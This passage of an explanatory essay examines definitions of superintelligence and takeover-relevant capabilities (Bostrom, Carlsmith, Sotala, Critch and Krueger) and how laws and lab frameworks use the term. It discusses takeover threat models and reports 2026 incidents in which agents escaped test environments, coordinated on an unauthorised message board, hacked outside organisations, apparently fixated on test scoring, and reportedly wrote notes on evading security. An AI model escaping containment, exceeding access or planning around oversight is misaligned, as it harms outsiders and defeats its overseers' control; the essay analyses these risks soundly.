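- *Technology research*, for developing weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- *Economic productivity*, for earning money to spend on taking over.

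Bostrom calls these "superpowers", and an AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. A program that could outwit any security team in the world would not have the hacking superpower if all the teams together could keep up with it. But an AI doesn't need all six superpowers at the start, because it may be able to use one to get another. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills.

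Bostrom also suggests that an agent with no more than human intelligence could eventually take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, well coordinated and unopposed. Humanity has the intelligence, but it isn't one agent and its members often oppose each other. So the strength of the opposition may matter as much as the agent's intelligence.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over their surroundings. Davis replies that the much larger increase in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a human as a human compares to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like that of an elephant to a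 mouse. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Davis's objection is a good reason not to infer power from intelligence alone. It is weaker against the list of six abilities, because an AI that could hack or persuade better than the rest of civilisation combined would be powerful however it compared with a mouse.

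### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" loosely for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, not for "optimization power", and says that very little in his argument depends on the word. He worries about systems with three properties.

The first is *advanced capability*. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, or even as good as people at everything. Which tasks bring power may change with society and technology.

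The second is *agentic planning*, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. By this standard, AlphaGo and some self-driving cars are planners, but thermostats and forest fires aren't. A forest fire reliably produces a certain kind of result, but it doesn't use a model to choose what to burn.

The third is *strategic awareness*, meaning that the model is broad and accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use this knowledge in its plans, so answering such questions correctly isn't enough.

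A system can have all three properties without being able to change its own code. So Carlsmith requires the environment model mentioned in the original question, but not the self-improvement. Self-improvement would matter if it gave a system one of the three properties that it lacked.

Several simpler systems may have the properties together even if none has them alone. Carlsmith imagines automating the work of a company's chief executive. One program proposes plans, a second predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks for other programs. No single program pursues higher earnings, but the combination plans for that goal with strategic awareness.

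Carlsmith emphasises planning and awareness because he thinks the most likely route to catastrophe is a system that seeks power. Such a system would resist people's efforts to contain it, whereas contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up but doesn't fight back. He accepts that a system that never sought power might do a lot of harm, but it would have only the power people had already given it, and it wouldn't try to keep that power when they intervened. This makes it harder to see why they would fail to contain it. The radar program is an exception, because nobody can intervene after the missiles have been launched.

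We could avoid this danger by not building such systems. Carlsmith gives reasons to think we may not need them. Translation and many other tasks don't seem to require strategic awareness, and specialised systems are often more useful. People have also made many poor predictions by assuming that a machine needs whatever abilities humans use for a task. But planning and strategic awareness are useful in business, politics and war, so many people will want systems that have them. These abilities may also be hard to keep out of a sophisticated system, even if nobody asks for them.

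### How much power is enough?

Sotala notes that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the abilities needed to take over the world. He argues that an AI with *only* those abilities would be just as worrying, though it would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Fox made the same point with a machine that could do everything except cook. Sotala calls the abilities needed for a takeover "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation. He also argues that an AI would only have to surpass us in the dimensions of intelligence that matter, so the fact that intelligence has many dimensions is no reason to dismiss superintelligence.

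How capable a system must be to be dangerous depends on its opponents. An AI's skill at biological warfare is a major risk only if it is high compared with the world's defences against biological attack. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* makes the same point about the advantage it is named after, which is Bostrom's term for a position strong enough for an agent to achieve complete world domination. A technology that would have given an agent this advantage in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

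Sotala (2019) argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that it may be unwise to consider only this extreme case, because domination is sometimes harder than destruction. An AI could wipe out humanity and be destroyed in the process without ever achieving domination. He therefore adds the concept of a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with at least ten million deaths.

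An AI might also try to take over long before it was sure of succeeding. Suppose it has a 5% chance now but only a 2% chance if it waits, because a rival AI may move first. If it cares only about succeeding, it should act now. The attempt would probably fail, but it might kill millions of people, and the resulting turmoil could leave institutions less able to deal with the next out-of-control AI.

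Critch and Krueger use the strictest definition. They call an AI *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and humans couldn't stop or reverse the transformation even if they all agreed and acted together. They suggest an AI might be prepotent if it could do science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined, copy itself too quickly for people to react, or manipulate whole nations into giving up their resources.

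They avoid starting from "superintelligence". They accept that a superintelligence would probably be enough to threaten our existence, but think some of the skills in Bostrom's definition are unnecessary for that. They also suspect that his reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be unstoppable assume it would behave roughly like a rational agent, which a fast-copying machine might not do.

A prepotent AI isn't necessarily harmful, since an unstoppable transformation could be good. Critch and Krueger call such an AI misaligned only if humanity couldn't survive it. They warn that this could easily happen by accident, because many possible changes to the Earth would make it uninhabitable for us. But their definition leaves out an AI that kept everyone alive and permanently powerless, which could still be an existential catastrophe.

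| Account | What the system needs | Whom it must outdo | Must it plan? | Must it improve itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's six abilities | Abilities that are useful for taking control | The rest of civilisation combined | Strategising is one of the six | Improving its own intelligence is one of the six |
| Carlsmith | Advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness | The best humans, at some tasks that bring power | Yes | No |
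| Sotala | Enough of a crucial capability to dominate the world or cause a catastrophe | Society's defences | Usually, since his AIs decide when to act | No, this is one route among several |
| Critch and Krueger | The ability to transform the Earth unstoppably | All humans acting together | No | No |

Prepotence and a decisive strategic advantage are so close to the danger itself that it takes little further argument to show that a system with either deserves concern. But nobody can safely test for them, because the only conclusive way to find out whether humanity can stop a system is to try. Carlsmith's properties are easier to check. Testers can compare a system with the best human hackers, and see whether its plans take account of being switched off. However, a system could have these properties and still be unable to overpower anyone. Carlsmith deliberately set his bar low enough to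 include some systems that aren't very threatening. He knows of no capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of risk, and doubts that there is one.

### Applying the conditions to the routing program

Taken together, these accounts suggest five questions to ask about a system:

- *Relevant abilities:* Can it do things that bring power over people, such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and research?
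- *Goals:* Is it pursuing anything that conflicts with what people need?
- *Access:* Which machines, bank accounts and people can it influence?
- *Margin over defenders:* How much better is it than whoever would try to stop it?
- *Scale:* How many copies are running, how fast do they work, and how much depends on them?

A system can be dangerous without all five of these factors. The radar program could cause a disaster through access alone. The factors can also compensate for one another. A persuasive system may talk someone into giving it access, and a large number of copies may make up for modest abilities.

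At stage 1, the routing program has a goal that could conflict with its owner's interests but no relevant abilities. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy before he realises he should have stopped six months earlier. The stage 1 program could ruin its firm in a similar way, but that would make it dangerous only in the everyday sense.

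The stage 2 program can influence people a little, for example by offering customers discounts or changing drivers' shifts. It has access to only one firm's staff and customers, and it has hardly any advantage over them. A driver who dislikes the shifts can resign, and the manager can delete the program.

At stage 3, the main difference is that the answers may change over time. The firm could check the program on the day it was installed and correctly find that it knew nothing about hacking, but the check would be out of date if the program later learned to break into other computers. Critch and Krueger allow for this by counting an AI as newly deployed when it becomes prepotent, even if people have been using it for years. But self-improvement doesn't automatically increase the program's advantage over defenders, who may be improving too, perhaps with the help of other AIs. The limits on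 prediction discussed earlier may also restrict that advantage.

The stage 4 program has nearly all the relevant abilities, so the danger depends heavily on the other four questions. Suppose one firm runs a single copy on a computer with no network connection, and a team of people checks every plan. Another firm runs 5,000 copies of the same program, with the same goal, and lets them send emails, make payments and sign contracts. Whether the program counts as a superintelligence has the same answer at both firms, but the second firm is taking a far greater risk. The first firm isn't entirely safe, because the program might persuade the people who check its work.

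Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed how well society could defend itself against a narrowly skilled program. One imagined a share-trading AI that acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would close the stock markets permanently before they tolerated this, and would then insist on signing paper documents in person on the trading floor. A third was more worried by an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to deal with the physical world. People can cancel trades or close an exchange, though not without harm, but they can't do without food deliveries for long. If most of a country's food depended on the shipping AI, switching it off would be a hard decision even if everybody knew how.

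### Persuasion and break-ins in 2026

Recent language models have already shown some of the relevant abilities. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This superhuman result matters because persuasion is on all four lists.

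But it is some way short of the level that Bostrom or Critch and Krueger have in mind. Getting someone to give to a charity is much easier than getting a guard to break the rules, or a nation to hand over its resources. "Three times as effective" is also a ratio, so if a canvasser raised an average of £1 per conversation, the AI would raise nearly £3. That is impressive, but it isn't control over people's decisions. The larger advantage may be scale, because a canvasser can talk to only a few dozen people a day, while a company can run as many copies of an AI as it can afford.

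The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what happens when such abilities come with access. At the end of that month, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) in *Der Spiegel* described a single agent, running on two OpenAI models, that escaped from a protected test environment, hacked into another AI company and stole data. The August reports by OpenAI and METR described many more agents. According to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed more interested in how their cybersecurity test was scored than in stealing the answers.

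OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had a relevant ability, got access they weren't supposed to have, and worked in large numbers, and for a week after the attack the company running them didn't know what they had done. Their apparent aim wasn't hostile to anyone. As instrumental convergence would lead us to expect, a system can harm people without hating them if breaking into their computers is a useful step towards another goal.

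On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The tests were set up wrongly, so attacks that should have stayed inside them reached real systems. A malicious software package from one model, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Human error gave the models access, which is enough to explain the harm to outsiders without assuming better abilities or worse goals.

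None of these systems was a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains. In August, people were still leading most of Anthropic's own AI research. The incidents therefore show that AI can harm people who have nothing to do with it, against its developers' intentions, without being a superintelligence.

The incidents don't establish an existential risk. Carlsmith's argument requires power-seeking that permanently disempowers all of humanity. Breaking into four organisations is very far from that, and knowing how a test is scored gives a system little lasting power. The incidents are mainly evidence for the first step of the argument restated without the word "intelligence", that people might build a system that can achieve its goals when others try to stop it. Even that evidence is limited, because OpenAI contained its agents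 once it knew about them.

Evidence that a system was preparing to escape human control would be more worrying. Schlak repeats a Reuters report, citing several sources, that OpenAI employees had found notes in which one of the company's own AIs described how future versions could get around internal security measures. If the notes are real, writing them looks more like power-seeking than the break-in does, because they would be useful beyond a single test. But Schlak says it is unclear whether either of the models behind the break-in wrote them, and second-hand reports can't show how capable the model was or whether it would have acted on such a plan.

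The limited damage so far isn't strong evidence of safety. People can only report the break-ins they notice, and a system far more capable than its defenders would be better at avoiding notice. The known cases are therefore likely to involve systems that could break in but couldn't stay hidden.

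## When does the label still matter?

OpenAI's agents would have got into Hugging Face whatever they were called. But the label may still change what people do about a system. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes, which are botanically fruit, were vegetables under a tariff that taxed imported vegetables but not fruit, so importers had to pay the tax. "Superintelligence" now appears in a bill that includes prison sentences, in a presidential order and in the name of talks between the United States and China. The effect of these texts depends partly on what the word means in them.

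### Rules built on the word

The best-known example is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The one-sentence statement doesn't define superintelligence, but its preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained the term as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without specifying the range of tasks.

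A petition can define superintelligence loosely, because people who understand the word differently can all sign, but a criminal law has to be more exact. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a law that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. In Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition, an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

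Language models already on sale match ordinary people at translation, programming, summarising and much else, so the summary's wording might ban products that millions of people use. The narrower wording probably wouldn't, but it still doesn't specify which humans the system must exceed. A model could be better than the average adult in most domains but worse than specialists in every one.

Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This part doesn't depend on anyone's view of intelligence. It resembles Critch and Krueger's idea of prepotence, and nobody can safely test for either.

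According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban systems that meet its definition of superintelligence and also those with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, adds that a temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Some such provision seems necessary, because a ban on developing superintelligence comes too late if the only way to recognise one is to finish it and see what it can do.

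The bill's chances have improved, though not by much. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If President Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need many Republican votes to reach the two thirds in each chamber required to override the veto. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in December that Trump had bristled at anything that might hold the industry back.

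Trump has given the word a much wider meaning. On 29 September 2026 he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). That meaning comes from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The stage 1 routing program fits this definition because it recommends an order of stops to meet an objective its owner chose. Federal agencies would therefore call it a super intelligence, although it can only plan routes.

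The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a separate definition. It doesn't specify whether he must publish the definition, and only Congress can make it law. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will make the term compulsory. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that companies could challenge such a rule as compelled speech.

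On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The long passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* don't define the term, and the commitments hardly need a definition. Companies promise to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to stop the models from hacking into other systems, and to have an outside auditor check these controls. The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, doesn't prescribe a common test, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of checking.

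### Rules built on measurable conditions

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ of these a second would take about 116 days to reach that total. The developer of such a model has to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents, whether or not it counts as a superintelligence.

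A developer can work out this number before training starts, which is a great advantage over waiting to see how capable the model is. But the number measures only the computation used in training. As algorithms get more efficient, a model that would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year might take only about 7 × 10²⁴ next year and fall below the threshold with the same abilities. The largest training runs have also grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, so more and more models above the threshold are well behind the best. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that one above it doesn't pose the relevant risks. These provisions help with awkward cases, but they depend on somebody's judgement.

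OpenAI instead looks at what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level and said it would restrict access to the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI did not need to settle whether Astra was a superintelligence to make this decision.

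Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping to make novel ones that could do far more damage. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it hadn't crossed CB-2. Perhaps that was correct, but the case shows that applying a capability level takes judgment. Someone has to decide how much help is too much, and here it was the company that makes the model.

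Self-improvement is harder to write into a rule of this kind. Chojecki suggests comparing a system that has changed itself with a frozen copy that hasn't. Suppose the stage 3 routing program scores 60 out of 100 on a set of deliveries before a change and 72 after it, while the frozen copy goes from 60 to 65. The change gets credit for only 7 points:

> (72 − 60) − (65 − 60) = 7

He also records how much of the work the system did itself, by asking who proposed the change, who made it and who checked it. A regulator could use such a score to decide when an earlier safety check is out of date. The regulator would also have to test for other abilities, because a program could learn to hack without raising its score, and a gain of 7 points at deliveries might not make it any more dangerous.

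### Which rules would catch the routing program?

Suppose each of these rules applied to the delivery firm. The table lists the ordinary stage 3 program separately from one that has taught itself to break into well-defended computers but still can't draft a contract or design an engine.

| Rule | Stage 3, deliveries only | Stage 3, can also hack | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it far outperforms everyone at nearly everything |
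| Sanders–Casar bill | Covered, because it can modify itself | Covered | Covered |
| "Super Intelligence" in the executive order | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU compute threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if training took enough computing |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Not covered | Covered if it hacks well enough | Covered if it hacks well enough |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it can give enough help with weapons |

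The definition in the Statement does not cover the hacking program, which is the stage 3 program most worth worrying about. The program fails at nearly everything people can do, so it is nowhere near a superintelligence, but it can still do harm. The EU threshold does not cover it either, because the Act defines a general-purpose model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and a program with two skills would be unlikely to meet that description. The Act also counts computing used to improve a model before its release, so a program that improves itself while in use fits the rule badly.

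The bill, by contrast, is too broad. If a program meets its definition just by modifying its own functions, the bill would ban the harmless stage 3 program, and perhaps a spam filter that adjusts its own settings overnight. The executive order's definition is broader still, but the order imposes no duties on private firms, so the delivery firm would lose nothing by being covered.

OpenAI's cyber level is the only rule in the table that distinguishes the two stage 3 programs, and it would do so only if someone repeated the tests after the program learned to hack. It also wouldn't cover a program that achieved its goal by talking to people, and in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The framework's separate category for AI self-improvement concerns how much a model speeds up AI research, so it wouldn't cover a program that only rewrote its own route search.

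None of the rows distinguishes a firm that runs one isolated copy of the stage 4 program from a firm that runs 5,000 copies with access to email and payments. Access and scale depend on how people use a program, so a rule about the program alone will miss them. The accord's requirement to stop models from hacking other systems comes closer because it covers controls as well as abilities.

The bill combines a broad ban with more specific triggers, which seems better than using either alone. The word "superintelligence" makes clear what the law is meant to prevent, including dangers that nobody has thought to test for, while the triggers are specific enough for developers to check. But the self-modification trigger would work better if it depended on what the changes allowed a system to do.

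### Products, contracts and diplomacy

Companies use these words for their own reasons. In a 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which he described as an AI that knows its users deeply, understands their goals and helps achieve them. This describes a service and sets no level of performance. A fairly ordinary assistant with a good memory could do quite well by that standard and still be far less capable than the machine that the Statement's signatories want to ban.

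The label can still matter when money depends on it. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end once the panel did so. The two companies could therefore have good reasons to disagree about whether a model was an AGI, even if they agreed about everything it could do.

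The label could matter in diplomacy, where the US and China use different names for the same talks. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *The Express Tribune*. The difference hardly matters while the two governments are only arranging to talk, but it would matter if they agreed to limit "super intelligence". In American official usage the term could mean almost any AI, while in most other writing it means only a machine beyond the human level. The bill would require American officials to seek an international ban, so negotiators might have to agree on a definition.

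The same confusion affects speeches. "We will only encourage superintelligence," Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, according to Common Dreams. As he used the word, he was promising to support the AI industry, but in the usual technical sense he was promising to help build what the bill would outlaw.

### Was GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The argument that followed was partly about ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve.

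The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model has available as it works. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that it was.

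Both scores can be correct because they belong to different systems, one of which has extra tools around the model. Sunehag's point about deciding what belongs to a system applies here. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its competitors, but the higher one may be more useful for judging danger, since anyone who wanted to misuse Astra would use whatever tools they could get. Neither score can show that Astra is an AGI, because the test covers one kind of problem and AGI requires competence at most cognitive tasks.

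People who care about the label have a reason to choose whichever score suits them. A company that wants to announce an AGI will prefer to cite 99.9%. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, the same company might prefer 62.7%, because a very high score could become evidence that it had built something illegal. It might also stop looking for set-ups in which its models do well, and everyone would then know less about what those models can do.

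### What does a forecast of AGI predict?

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts when AGI will arrive. For its forecasts, AGI exists once most of the panel agrees that an AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The median year was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their confidence.

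Letting a panel decide is a reasonable way to settle a question about a vague word, because the obvious alternative, a fixed list of tests, can give odd results. One well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires the system to assemble a model car, which would rule out the stage 4 routing program because it has no hands. But a panel makes each forecaster predict both what machines will be able to do and what other experts will be willing to call them, so a change in the forecast may come from either.

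The stage 4 program shows that such a forecast can be a poor guide to the danger. Suppose the program outdid nearly every lawyer, engineer and security expert but was a mediocre speech therapist. The panel could correctly say that AGI hadn't arrived, even if the program had already broken into several banks. A question about whether any company would place a model at OpenAI's Critical cyber level would have had an answer on 1 September 2026. That answer would also have depended on a company's judgement, but a bank would have learned more about its security from it than from a median forecast of 2050.

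### Two mistakes the label can cause

One mistake is to stop worrying about a system because it is "not a superintelligence". The delivery firm would make this mistake if it inspected its stage 3 program only once. A government could make it by passing a law that applies only to machines that far outperform everybody at nearly everything, and treating anything less capable as an ordinary product.

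The opposite mistake is false alarm. A newspaper reader who knows the usual meaning of the word might be frightened to learn that a federal agency is using "super intelligence" to sort its mail. The Associated Press still explains superintelligence as AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, so the reader may see the word used both ways on the same day. After enough of these stories, they may conclude that the word is only advertising and ignore a laboratory's warning that it has built AI that exceeds human-level intelligence.
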